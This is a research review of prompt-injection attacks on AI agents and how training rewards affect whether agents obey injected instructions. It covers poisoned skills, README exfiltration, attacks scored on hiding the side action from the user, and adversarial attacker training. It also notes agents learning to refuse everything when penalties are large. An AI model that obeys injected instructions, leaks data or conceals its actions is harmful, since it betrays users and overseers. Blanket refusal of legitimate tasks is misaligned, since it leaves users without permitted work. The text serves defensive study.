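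BLINDSPOT counts any run in which the agent carries out a prohibited action as an unsafe completion, whether or not the agent also finishes the user's legitimate task. Its unsafe completion rate therefore does not separate runs in which the agent completed both tasks from runs in which it completed only the injected one. Among 13 models, this rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3. A model could have a low unsafe rate and still complete most legitimate tasks. Llama-3.3-70B had an unsafe rate of 7% and completed 97% of legitimate tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe rate of 4% and completed 72%.

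### Why whole-state comparison is hard to scale

A task-completion reward can rely on comparing the whole database only if the task has one correct end state. Yao and colleagues had to ensure this by hand. If the instructions didn't specify a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different one in each run and produce a different database. They drafted each task, ran an agent on it, studied the result and revised the wording until they were certain it was unambiguous. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates. Even so, *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers found dozens of invalid tasks in the benchmark.

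Many useful requests have no single correct result. An agent asked to arrange a meeting might choose any of several free times, and two good agents would write different invitations. *EnvFactory* (2026), which generates simulated environments for training, responds by combining several imperfect signals:

$$R=\alpha R_{\text{traj}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{state}}-\gamma P_{\text{length}}$$

Here R_traj measures how well the agent's calls match a reference sequence, R_state compares the final databases, and P_length penalises long runs. The weights α and γ set the balance between them. The combined score accommodates more valid runs, but it also makes the frame condition one term among several. An agent that follows the reference sequence and then changes the payee could lose the state score and keep most of the sequence score.

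Pysklo and colleagues apply a strict frame condition but don't require an identical end state. Each task specifies the expected changes and any fields to ignore, such as timestamps, and any other change fails the run. Their 224 tasks use replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The Slack replica stores each message as a record, so an extra message to an outsider would count as an unexpected change. They used the system to test nine models, but a developer could also use its results as a reward.

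This kind of check requires somebody to build a replica of every service the agent can affect and write the list of changes for every task. It cannot detect changes outside the replica. Pysklo and colleagues leave out internal effects such as notifications, which they consider irrelevant to their tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which compares the final database with a reference in 507 business cases, adds separate checks for requirements that the database cannot establish. When an agent works with a live bank, an email provider and the open web, no developer can take a snapshot of everything before and after a run, or inspect the recipient's computer for a copy of a leaked statement.

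## How often do agents do both, and does training raise the rate?

The problem with task-completion rewards is more serious if agents often carry out an injected instruction and still complete the user task. Few studies count such runs, and most report only an attack success rate and a utility under attack. *INFUSE* (2026), for example, averages the two separately for each task, over 26,220 attacked runs by 19 models.

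### Why two separate rates are not enough

Let a be the attack success rate, u the utility under attack, and j the joint rate, which is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does both. The limits given earlier for Gemma and GPT-4o follow from a general rule:

$$\max(0,\;a+u-1)\;\le\;j\;\le\;\min(a,u)$$

Multiplying a by u gives a single figure instead of a range, but it is correct only if agents complete the user task equally often whether or not they obey the injected instruction. They may not, and this matters for training because a task-completion reward encourages obedience when agents complete the user task more often in runs where they obey.

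The solution is to record both verdicts for every run and count the runs where both are positive. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) does this for 108 attacks on agents:

$$j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,t_i$$

Here a_i is 1 if the attack succeeded in case i, and t_i is 1 if the agent completed the legitimate task in that case. The published averages would not even give reliable limits on j, because the attack success rate covers all 108 cases and the task success rate covers only 84 of them.

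### Studies that count both outcomes

*SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on how often agents do both. It studies skills, which are installable packages of instructions, reference documents and scripts for a particular kind of work. In the main scenario, an attacker publishes a skill with harmful content, a user installs it, and the agent uses it during an ordinary task. Fixed programs check whether the harm occurred. Across six agents and 687 attacks, the agent completed the user's task and the attack succeeded in 30.1% of runs on average. Among runs where the attack succeeded, the agent completed the user's task in 48.1%.

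The first three columns of figures below come from the published results, and the last two follow from them.

| Agent | Attack succeeded | User task completed | Both | Task completion when the attack succeeded | Task completion when it failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 48.6% | 24.7% | 47% | 50% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 48.8% | 10.8% | 39% | 52% |
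| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 48.0% | 43.1% | 50% | 36% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 51.2% | 42.8% | 53% | 45% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 55.7% | 36.5% | 57% | 53% |
| OpenCode, Qwen3.6 27B | 53.9% | 34.3% | 22.9% | 42% | 25% |

Multiplying the two separate rates gives 25.5% for Sonnet 4.6, close to the true 24.7%. The product is too low for Qwen (18.5% against 22.9%) and too high for Opus 4.7 (13.4% against 10.8%).

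In the last two columns, four of the six agents were more likely to complete the user task in runs with a successful attack than in runs without one. If the same gaps appeared among repeated runs of a single task, a task-completion reward would push those four agents towards carrying out the harmful action and the two Claude agents away from it. Ning and colleagues ran each attack only once per agent, so it is unknown whether the gaps would appear there. The gaps may partly reflect which tasks were paired with which attacks, and those for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are small enough to be noise.

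A gap is plausible in either direction. Ning and colleagues found that many attacks failed only because the agent never opened the poisoned file. Such an agent avoids the harm but may also miss the skill's help with the user's task. Opus 4.7, however, explicitly declined to follow the harmful content in 37.8% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.4. An agent that recognises the harmful part and works around it can stay safe and still finish the task.

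These joint rates probably don't carry over directly to injections in emails or payment records. Users install skills for agents to follow, which makes obedience more likely. Some of the attacks are also in scripts, so an agent can cause the harm by running a file it hasn't read. Against Sonnet 4.6, attacks in scripts succeeded 88.0% of the time and attacks in documents 46.9%, but documents were more effective against GPT-5.4. The attacks were also selected, because an automated reviewer had discarded weak candidates.

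In a second scenario, the poisoned skill does no visible harm in the first task but alters itself so that the harm occurs when the agent next uses it. The average joint rate was lower, at 19.6%. But a reward that covers a single run can miss the main harm in this scenario, because the first task can end successfully, with the skill already altered, before that harm occurs.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) measures how many of the runs that fully completed the user task also contained a successful attack. The share ranged from 24.2% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to 53.6% for Codex with GLM-5.1. If a developer rewarded completion alone, that share of the full-reward runs would also reinforce the side action. The same calculation on the figures from Ning and colleagues gives 22% for Opus 4.7 and 90% for GPT-5.4.

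*SIR* (2026) tests computer-use agents, which operate a graphical screen. Its automated attack counts as successful only if the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's goal in the same run. Three agents did so in 54%, 28% and 24% of 50 cases. When the agents achieved the attacker's goal, they nearly always finished the user's task too (in 27 of 30 runs for the first agent, 14 of 16 for the second and 12 of 12 for the third). This share is much higher than the 48.1% in *SkillHarm*, but the attack in *SIR* was designed to achieve both goals. There were also no comparison runs without an injection, so it's unclear whether the attack caused the few failures on user tasks.

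### Can an injection leave the user's task unharmed?

*Learning to Inject* presents AutoInject, an automated attack that learns from whether the agent carried out the injected task and whether it completed the user's task. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash on AgentDojo, the attack succeeded for 39.62% of task pairs. Utility was 64.81% under attack and 47.42% without an attack, so the model appeared to do the user's work better under attack.

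Much of that improvement probably comes from the scoring. AutoInject makes up to 260 attempts on each pair and stops when one achieves both goals. Utility under attack takes the best result from those attempts, while the no-attack figure matches a single pass over AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, of which the model completed 46. If every attempt had an independent 47.42% chance of success, two attempts would be enough to raise the score to 72%, though the true gain would be smaller because real tasks vary in difficulty. The mix of tasks also differs, because the attacked figure counts a user task once for each injection paired with it.

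The table applies the limits above to the results of *Learning to Inject*. Under the paper's scoring, the joint rate is the share of task pairs for which at least one attempt achieved both goals.

| Model | Utility without attack | Utility under AutoInject | Attack success | Limits on the joint rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.42% | 64.81% | 39.62% | 4.4% to 39.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.45% | 41.77% | 58.00% | 0% to 41.8% |
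| GPT-4o-mini | 73.20% | 64.28% | 50.37% | 14.7% to 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 39.18% | 60.38% | 47.97% | 8.4% to 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 80.41% | 90.20% | 11.49% | 1.7% to 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking tasks only) | 75.00% | 98.52% | 12.59% | 11.1% to 12.6% |

The Gemini 2.0 Flash result therefore puts almost no bounds on the joint rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures narrow the range much more, despite its low attack success rate. For at least 88% of the pairs in which the attack succeeded, some attempt also completed the user's banking task.

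Other attacks do damage the user's task. When the most successful hand-written attack replaced a plain injected instruction on the same task pairs, attack success against GPT-4o-mini rose from 3.16% to 22.87% and utility fell from 60.17% to 38.78%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success rose from 0.53% to 23.60% and utility fell from 41.94% to 27.08%. The simplest explanation is that the agent abandoned the user's task in many of the additional runs where it obeyed the injection. If so, a task-completion reward would already penalise those runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash again behaved differently, with attack success rising from 0.53% to 8.01% while utility barely changed (34.14% to 33.93%).

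Results also differ when an attacker prepares the injected text on one model and uses it unchanged on another, without repeated attempts. In one test, with a single injected goal and 16 banking tasks, GPT-4o-mini obeyed the injection in 45.0% of runs and completed the user task in 42.1%, slightly above its 37.5% without an attack. In another, with eight task pairs drawn from all four AgentDojo settings, Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed in 55.8% of runs but completed the user task in only 6.7%, down from 50.0%, so it did both in at most 6.7% of runs. Eight pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows that an agent can often obey injections while rarely doing both tasks in the same run, which is the behaviour a task-completion reward overlooks.

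The joint rate therefore depends heavily on the attacker's goal, and evaluations that use only crude attacks may underestimate how often agents do both.

### What the user finds out

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, examined whether the agent's final answer reveals the side action. They analysed 2,087 AgentDojo runs in which existing attacks had succeeded against four models with no defence in place. GPT-4o read each final answer and judged whether it disclosed the injected action, for example by mentioning the attacker's account number. The researchers also recorded whether the agent returned to the user task after the injected action or ended the run there.

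Agents went back to the user task in 67.70% of undisclosed successes and ended the run at the injected action in 70.92% of disclosed ones. These percentages and the published success rates give the following counts.

| Final answer | Went back to the user task | Ended at the injected action | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did not disclose the injected action | 675 | 322 | 997 |
| Disclosed it | 317 | 773 | 1,090 |
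| Total | 992 | 1,095 | 2,087 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to these agents' final answers, which tend to summarise whatever the agent did last. In the banking example, an agent that emails the statement and then adds up the March payments will probably report only the total, while one that stops after sending the email is more likely to mention the email.

The 992 runs in which the agent went back to work show that agents often resume the user's task after obeying an attacker, but they are not a count of runs that did both. The labels don't test whether the agent completed the user's task, so an undisclosed success is not necessarily a joint success. An agent can go back to a sum, for example, and get it wrong. An agent can also do both without going back to work, for example if it pays the user's bill first and then ends the run with the injected action.

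Disclosure also varied widely between attacks. Against Llama 3.3 70B, one attack succeeded in 32.14% of runs but went undisclosed in only 2.63%. An attack that Lee and colleagues designed to stay hidden succeeded about as often (32.46%) but went undisclosed in 23.81%. Task Shield, a per-action monitor, reduced that attack's success rate on all four models, though most of the remaining successes were undisclosed.

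Concealment was also a scoring criterion in a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

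In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's reply met criteria that always included not revealing the injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the second test. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action far less often, and only 23.7% of those attempts passed the second test, as its replies revealed the injection more often.

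The competition didn't score whether the agent completed the user's task, and whether it concealed the attack is a poor measure of that. In one scenario, the user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The injected instruction is to post a one-star review instead and tell the user that the five-star review is online. An agent that obeys conceals the attack but fails the user's task. A check on the stored review would give it no reward, while a judge that reads only the reply could give it full marks.

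The competition's success rates do not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Dziemian and colleagues say the results are an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The 50 most active participants also accounted for about 88% of the activity.

A study of README files, the documents that explain how to install and use software, found higher success rates. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) took 500 real READMEs, added instructions to leak private files, and gave them to a computer-use agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The agent leaked the data in up to 85% of cases under the conditions most favourable to the attacker. A leak counted only if the private data reached an outside server.

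The type of action made a large difference. With the instruction in the README itself, the agent uploaded the private file in six of seven upload trials but emailed it in only one of seven email trials. Kao and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat email as risky but don't apply the same caution to file operations.

The study measured completion of the installation separately from obedience to the injected instruction, so it doesn't show how often agents did both. The two could easily go together in this type of task, because an agent can't install software from a README without following the README's instructions.

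People may also miss injected instructions. Kao and colleagues asked 15 university participants to review three READMEs each for clarity, and none identified the injected instructions. The researchers deliberately didn't call it a security review, so the result reflects ordinary reading and doesn't show what a careful audit would find.

### Does training on completion make agents more obedient?

All of these results come from finished models, which also differ in their safety training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training on task completion. In the public competition, models that scored higher on a difficult science test had slightly lower attack success rates, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Isolating the effect requires testing the same model before and after agent training.

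In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) trained models on demonstrations of ordinary web and coding tasks. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so there was no reward or reinforcement learning. They then tested the models on harmful requests from the user, such as a request to buy illegal drugs.

| Model and type of work | Ordinary tasks completed, before → after | Harmful requests carried out, before → after | Harmful requests refused, before → after |
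| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.42% → 22.42% | 32.88% → 64.38% | 26.03% → 6.85% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.45% → 16.97% | 20.55% → 54.79% | 4.11% → 4.11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.03% → 7.27% | 49.32% → 60.27% | 2.74% → 10.96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.77% → 71.77% | 43.38% → 66.06% | 15.17% → 2.60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.80% → 83.87% | 50.23% → 77.82% | 19.86% → 3.15% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.12% → 70.16% | 30.09% → 41.96% | 40.05% → 37.01% |

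Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on web tasks rose by 20.0 percentage points. Harmful actions also increased, by 38.09% according to the paper's introduction but by 31.5 points according to the results table.

Some of that increase reflects greater competence. The share of harmful web tasks that Llama neither refused nor completed fell from 41.1% to 28.8% after fine-tuning, which accounts for 12.3 of the 31.5 points. The drop in refusals accounts for the other 19.2. GLM-4-9B's refusal rate didn't change, so its increase came entirely from finishing more of the harmful tasks it attempted. But better performance on ordinary work can't explain Llama's coding results, because its success on ordinary tasks stayed at 71.77% while the share of harmful requests it carried out rose by 22.7 points.

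The lost refusals were fairly easy to restore. Hahm and colleagues used a language model to find a short prefix for the agent's responses that prompts it to refuse harmful requests. Adding this prefix raised refusal rates by an average of 66.2% for web agents and 44.6% for coding agents, and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 1.8%.

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) come closer to the question in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* because they used reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions with a search tool. The reward depended on whether the final answer matched the correct one, plus a term for using the right format. The training data contained only ordinary questions, and the tests used harmful requests on topics such as cybercrime and fake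 news.

Training did not lower the models' refusal scores. The trained Qwen model scored 92.5% against 91.8% for the original, and the trained Llama model scored 97.1% against 96.2%. But when the models had to begin with a search, before they could refuse, the trained models wrote less safe queries. Their query safety scores were up to 68.6% lower than the original model's for Qwen and up to 69.6% lower for Llama. The original models usually turned the harmful request into a safer query, such as one about the legal consequences of money laundering, while the trained models tended to search for the harmful request itself and then keep searching.

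Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward. A query that closely follows the user's question is more likely to find the answer, so training strengthens the tendency to search for exactly what the user asked. Over 200 training steps, accuracy rose while the safety of searches fell. GRPO reduced safety more than PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the value of each step with a second model. The researchers suggest this is because GRPO gives every token in a successful run the same credit.

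Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy. They found a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished harmful search queries from harmless ones, and deducted reward when a query moved towards the harmful side. Training with this deduction restored the original level of safety without lowering accuracy. The reinforcement learning needed no harmful examples, but they had used 600 harmful instructions to find the pattern beforehand.

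Both studies show that training on harmless work can weaken a model's resistance to harmful requests, but neither tests injections. The harmful requests in these studies come from the user, so a safe model has to recognise that the request is harmful. To resist an injection, an agent has to recognise that an instruction came from someone without the authority to give it. The requested action may look harmless, as changing a payee does, because it is an ordinary banking operation when the user asks for it. A model could lose one of these abilities and keep the other.

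### An experiment that would answer the question

No published study appears to have measured how often agents obey injected instructions before and after reinforcement learning on task completion alone. The closest is the OpenClaw experiment by Wang and colleagues, but all of its training tasks asked the agent to carry out instructions in a file or message, so it could not show the effect of training on a more typical mix of tasks.

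A direct test would start with one model and train four copies of it with GRPO on the same user tasks.

| Copy | Injected instructions in training? | Reward | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | No | User task completed | Shows whether ordinary training makes the agent more obedient to injections |
| B | Yes | User task completed | Shows what happens when obeying neither earns nor costs reward directly |
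| C | Yes | Random, with as many successes as in B | Measures drift caused by the algorithm itself |
| D | Yes | User task completed with no side action | Confirms that this training setup can reduce obedience |

The researchers would test every copy on new user tasks and new injections, before training and at regular intervals during it. They would record which of the four possible outcomes each run produced, using separate checks for the user task and the side action. They would also need to record whether the agent read the injected instruction. Otherwise, they couldn't distinguish an agent that had become more willing to obey from one that had become more thorough and opened more messages.

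The comparison between B and C matters most, because if B becomes more obedient than C, the task-completion reward is responsible. Before training, researchers could run the original model many times on each training task to see whether the runs that obey succeed more often than the others. If the theory is right, B should become more obedient on the tasks where they do and less obedient on the tasks where they don't. The training set should therefore include some tasks that require the agent to follow directions in a tool result, such as installing software from a README, and some that don't, such as the March total.

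Detecting a modest change, such as the difference between attack success rates of 40% and 45%, would take about 1,500 independent runs of each copy at each test. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running AgentDojo's 949 task pairs twice would provide 1,898 runs, although repeated runs of the same pair are not fully independent. The experiment should also use several training runs per copy, since chance differences between groups could push a single run in either direction.

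## What changes when the whole run is penalised for a side action?

Developers can penalise side actions by planting injected instructions in the training tasks and writing a check for each one. They then score every run on whether the agent completed the user task and whether it carried out the injected instruction. The penalty is trajectory-level because a side action anywhere in the run lowers the score of the whole run. Let s(τ) be 1 if the check detects the side action in trajectory τ and 0 if it doesn't. As before, c(τ) is 1 if the user task passes the success check.

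### Two ways to write the penalty

An all-or-nothing reward pays only if the agent completes the user task and leaves the injected instruction alone:

$$R(\tau)=c(\tau)\,\big(1-s(\tau)\big)$$

A subtractive reward scores completion as usual and takes off a fixed penalty λ for the side action:

$$R(\tau)=c(\tau)-\lambda\,s(\tau)$$

| Outcome | Task completion only | All-or-nothing | Subtractive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
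| Task only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both completed | 1 | 0 | 1 − λ |
| Injection only | 0 | 0 | −λ |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards distinguish "both completed" from "task only", but the all-or-nothing reward gives a run that leaks and fails the same score as one that only fails. This matters on hard tasks. Suppose four runs in each group of eight leak, and the other four each have a 10% chance of success. All four runs that don't leak will fail in about 66% of groups. Every run in those groups then scores zero, so the all-or-nothing reward doesn't penalise the leaks, whereas a subtractive reward would.

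In the earlier example of eight runs, three of the four obeying runs and three of the four others reported the correct March total, so the obeying runs' advantages summed to zero. The all-or-nothing reward scores all four obeying runs 0, which brings that sum to about −3.10. Comparing the whole database gave the same figure for a changed payee, but a check for the side action itself can also cover the emailed statement.

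The table shows each run's advantage under several rewards.

| Reward | Obeys, completes task | Obeys, fails task | Ignores, completes task | Ignores, fails task | Sum over obeying runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task completion only | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing | −0.77 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −3.10 |
| Subtractive, λ = 0.5 | 0 | −2.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
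| Subtractive, λ = 1 | −0.38 | −1.89 | +1.13 | −0.38 | −3.02 |
| Subtractive, λ = 3 | −0.80 | −1.44 | +1.12 | +0.48 | −3.84 |

Raising the penalty λ from 1 to 3 adds little, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores and the penalty widens that spread. A larger penalty also weakens the signal about the user task. Among runs that ignore the injection, the gap between the normalised scores of successes and failures shrinks from 2.31 with no penalty to 1.51 at λ = 1 and 0.64 at λ = 3.

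When all eight runs complete the user task, a task-completion reward provides no signal, but either penalty would give each of the four obeying runs an advantage of −1. With a penalty, better credit assignment can also give the email itself a negative advantage. Suppose the agent obeys half the time and completes the task 75% of the time whether or not it obeys. Its expected all-or-nothing reward before the decision is 0.375. Sending the email reduces that to 0, so the email's advantage is −0.375. Under a task-completion reward, the email's advantage is zero because sending it doesn't change the completion rate.

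### How often must the check catch the side action?

The calculations so far assume a perfect check. Suppose instead that obeying runs complete the user task at rate p₁ and the others at rate p₀, and that the check catches a share d of side actions, whether or not the run succeeds. Under the all-or-nothing reward, obeying is worth p₁(1 − d) on average and ignoring is worth p₀. Obeying therefore costs reward only if

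$$d>1-\frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

Under the subtractive reward, obeying is worth p₁ − λd, so the condition is

$$\lambda d>p_1-p_0$$

If runs that obey the injected instruction complete the task 80% of the time and other runs 70%, obeying lowers the expected all-or-nothing reward only when the check catches more than 12.5% of side actions. With the subtractive reward, obeying lowers the expected reward only when the penalty times the detection rate exceeds 0.1. The detection rate must therefore be above 10% for a penalty of 1 and above 20% for a penalty of 0.5. A penalty of 0.05, similar to the deduction for an extra tool call in some rewards, would be too small even with a perfect check.

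False alarms raise the required detection rate. If the check also flags 5% of the runs that ignored the injection, the required rate is about 17% under the all-or-nothing reward, and the condition for the subtractive penalty becomes λ(d − 0.05) > 0.1.

The gap in completion rates may be larger than ten points, which would make these thresholds harder to meet. In *SkillHarm*, the Qwen agent completed 42% of user tasks when the attack succeeded and 25% when it failed. If repeated runs of a single task showed the same gap, the all-or-nothing threshold would be about 40%. The best model judge in the AgentHorizon test identified 24.1% of bad side effects, which would be enough for the 12.5% threshold but not for the 40% one.

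An average detection rate can also hide the fact that a check misses one kind of side action entirely. A check might catch every emailed statement but no changed payees. For the changed payee, d is zero, so training does not penalise that side action, just as it would not under a task-completion reward.

### Why researchers train an attacker too

A penalty has no effect under GRPO if the agent always obeys the injected instruction, because all eight runs in a group lose the same amount. If the agent obeys 95% of the time, in 66% of groups it will still obey in all eight runs. Some developers therefore train the agent to imitate examples of the behaviour they want before they use reinforcement learning.

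The opposite problem appears later, when the agent rarely obeys the injections. An agent that obeys 1% of the time does so at least once in only 8% of groups, so a fixed set of attacks soon provides little training signal. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested this by fixing the attacks in *CoDeL*, a method that normally trains an agent against a changing set of injections. The attack success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, leaving little to correct in the other six. A common solution is to train the attacker too, so that some injections keep working.

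OpenAI has done this on the largest scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model trained against several defender models at once, with about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. For each exercise, the training system selects a user task, a place where an outsider could insert text (such as an email body) and a goal for the attacker, such as sending an access key to an outside address. The attacker writes the injection and the defender continues its task. The system then checks whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender completed the task. It rewards the defender for resisting the attack and completing the task, though the exact scores vary between environments.

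In one published example of "both completed", a user asked how much one item in Apple's accounts had changed between 2006 and 2007, and the injected instruction was to upload stored login credentials. GPT-5.3-codex uploaded them and answered $0.8 billion. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, gave the same answer without uploading them, so a task-completion reward would score the two runs equally.

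Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 in an internal copy of the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. GPT-Red's attacks succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts, and none of the competition's human-written attacks worked. The model did worse on harder tests held out of training, including the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks and all agentic coding tasks. Its robustness on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although grading errors and ambiguous tasks can keep any model below 100%.

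It is unclear how much of this robustness comes from the form of the reward. The published results compare successive OpenAI models, which differ in many other ways. OpenAI had also been training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2.

### Results from smaller systems

Wang, Li and colleagues used a simple version of the all-or-nothing reward in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025), nine months before GPT-Red. Their system, ARLAS, trains a web agent against an attacker that adds text to the pages the agent reads. The agent holds made-up private data, such as a password. It gets +1 for completing the task and −1 if it fails, runs out of steps or includes any of the private data in a tool call. GRPO's advantages don't change if a developer adds a constant to every score or multiplies every score by the same positive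 number, so these scores have the same effect as 1 and 0.

With Gemma 3 12B as the agent, ARLAS reduced the average leak rate across all test conditions from 19% to 12%. Against the strongest attacker, the rate fell from 55% to 34%. Task success without an attack rose from 38% to 56%. On AgentDojo, which was not part of training, attack success fell only slightly, from 6.3% to 5.4%.

Wang, Li and colleagues also trained an agent only to complete tasks, which comes close to the before-and-after measurement that the studies in the previous section lack. The agent's task success without an attack rose to 59%, but its average leak rate stayed at 19% and its attack success rate on AgentDojo rose to 8.0%. These results don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the completion-only version also removed the adversarial training.

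*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a subtractive reward. A judge model scores the whole run +1 or −1 for safety and, separately, +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task. The two scores sum to 2(c − s), which under GRPO is equivalent to a penalty of λ = 1. A run that leaks the bank statement and reports the correct total scores 0, the same as a run that does neither. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which studies how to combine several rewards, also gives completion and security equal weight.

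Training a Qwen3-8B agent this way lowered its attack success rate on AgentDojo from 22.20% to 6.18% and raised its utility under attack from 53.64% to 66.52%. These figures imply that "task only" became more common. It could account for at most 53.64% of runs before training, and it accounted for at least 60.3% afterwards, even if the agent also completed the user task every time an attack succeeded. The same reward with a fixed attacker lowered the attack success rate to 6.71%, so most of the reduction did not require a learning attacker. On tougher tasks written by the final version of the trained attacker, the final agent still behaved unsafely 49.82% of the time, down from 92.59% for the original model.

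### Training on injections without the penalty

Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, trained a web agent against injections but did not penalise side actions in successful runs. The agent practises on web pages that a language model simulates, and a judge decides whether it completed the task. A completed run scores +1. A failed run scores 0 if the attacker had named a target action and the agent avoided it, and −1 otherwise.

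For the eight banking runs, these scores give the obeying runs a total advantage of about −0.72 (leaving out an adjustment for task difficulty), compared with −3.10 for the all-or-nothing reward. The −0.72 comes entirely from the one obeying run that failed the user task. If every run had completed it, the total would be zero.

The attacker's reward has a similar gap. The attacker earns credit only when its injection turns a successful run into a failed one, so it isn't rewarded for finding injections that leave the user's task intact. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the kind of attack this reward encourages. A user asked a browser agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive and never wrote the reply, so a task-completion reward already penalises the run.

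The agent's completion rate under attack rose from 48.07% to 57.48% against the three attackers used in training, and from 23.00% to 30.72% against Kimi-K3, a frontier model not used in training. About two thirds of the 9.41-point gain against the training attackers came from training on ordinary tasks, before the agent had seen any injections. Hashmi and colleagues did not measure how often the attacker reached its goal, so the results can't show whether the agent became less likely to complete the task while also doing what the attacker wanted. The benchmark's tasks do forbid a few specific actions, such as pressing a "Reset all" button, so the judge can fail a run that includes one of them.

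### Making sure refusal does not pay

An agent can avoid every penalty by refusing any task in which it sees an injection, and it would earn the full reward for doing so if training rewarded only safety. CoDeL provides the best evidence on how safety and task rewards work together, although it scores individual steps instead of whole runs. One term scores how the step responds to the injection, and another scores whether the step advances the user task. Yang, Ou and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent with each term removed in turn. They count utility under attack only when the agent completes the user task and does not obey the injection, so subtraction gives the share of runs in which the agent neither completed the task nor obeyed the injection.

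| Agent, tested on AgentDojo | Obeyed the injection | Task only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 36.4% | 43.2% | 20.4% |
| After imitation only | 14.4% | 41.9% | 43.7% |
| Full training, no safety term | 23.7% | 40.7% | 35.6% |
| Full training, no progress term | 11.9% | 49.2% | 38.9% |
| Full training | 4.2% | 83.1% | 12.7% |

Without the safety term, the agent obeyed injected instructions more often than it had after imitation alone. Training on progress seems to have undone part of what the agent had learned from the examples. When the progress term was removed instead, the agent rarely obeyed injected instructions, but it also often failed to do the user's work.

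The all-or-nothing reward can't make refusal better than trying. Refusing scores 0, and no attempt can score less. A subtractive reward can go below zero, so the penalty has an upper limit as well as a lower one. If the agent completes the user task at rate p and obeys at rate o, and the check is perfect, trying is worth p − λo. Refusing is worth 0, so it becomes the better choice when

$$\lambda>\frac{p}{o}$$

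In the eight banking runs, that limit is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. A penalty of 3 exceeds it, which is why the run that ignored the injection but failed the user task got a positive advantage (+0.48). If the agent obeys injections more often than it completes tasks, a penalty of 1, as in AgentSafeEvo, makes refusing everything score better than trying. The limit rises as the agent learns to resist injections, so a large penalty is riskiest early in training.

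Yang, Ou and colleagues used a similar calculation to set their penalty for obeying at −8. The total reward is 3.20 for acting on harmless content, −10.50 for acting on an attack, and −0.50 for declining and then stopping. Declining therefore has the higher expected reward once the chance of an attack exceeds about 27%. They rejected a penalty of −5 as too permissive because it raises this threshold to about 35%. They also rejected −12, which lowers the threshold to about 21%, because they expected the agent to start refusing everything.

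The size of the penalty may matter less than this suggests. CoDeL uses GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each reward term within the group before adding them. If every response in a group either refuses or obeys the injection, penalties of −5, −8 and −12 all produce the same advantages. The exact number matters only when some responses get the intermediate score for unclear cases. Separate standardisation also stops a large safety penalty from outweighing the reward for progress on the user task. With ordinary GRPO, the attack success rate was 11.0%, compared with 4.2% for the full method.

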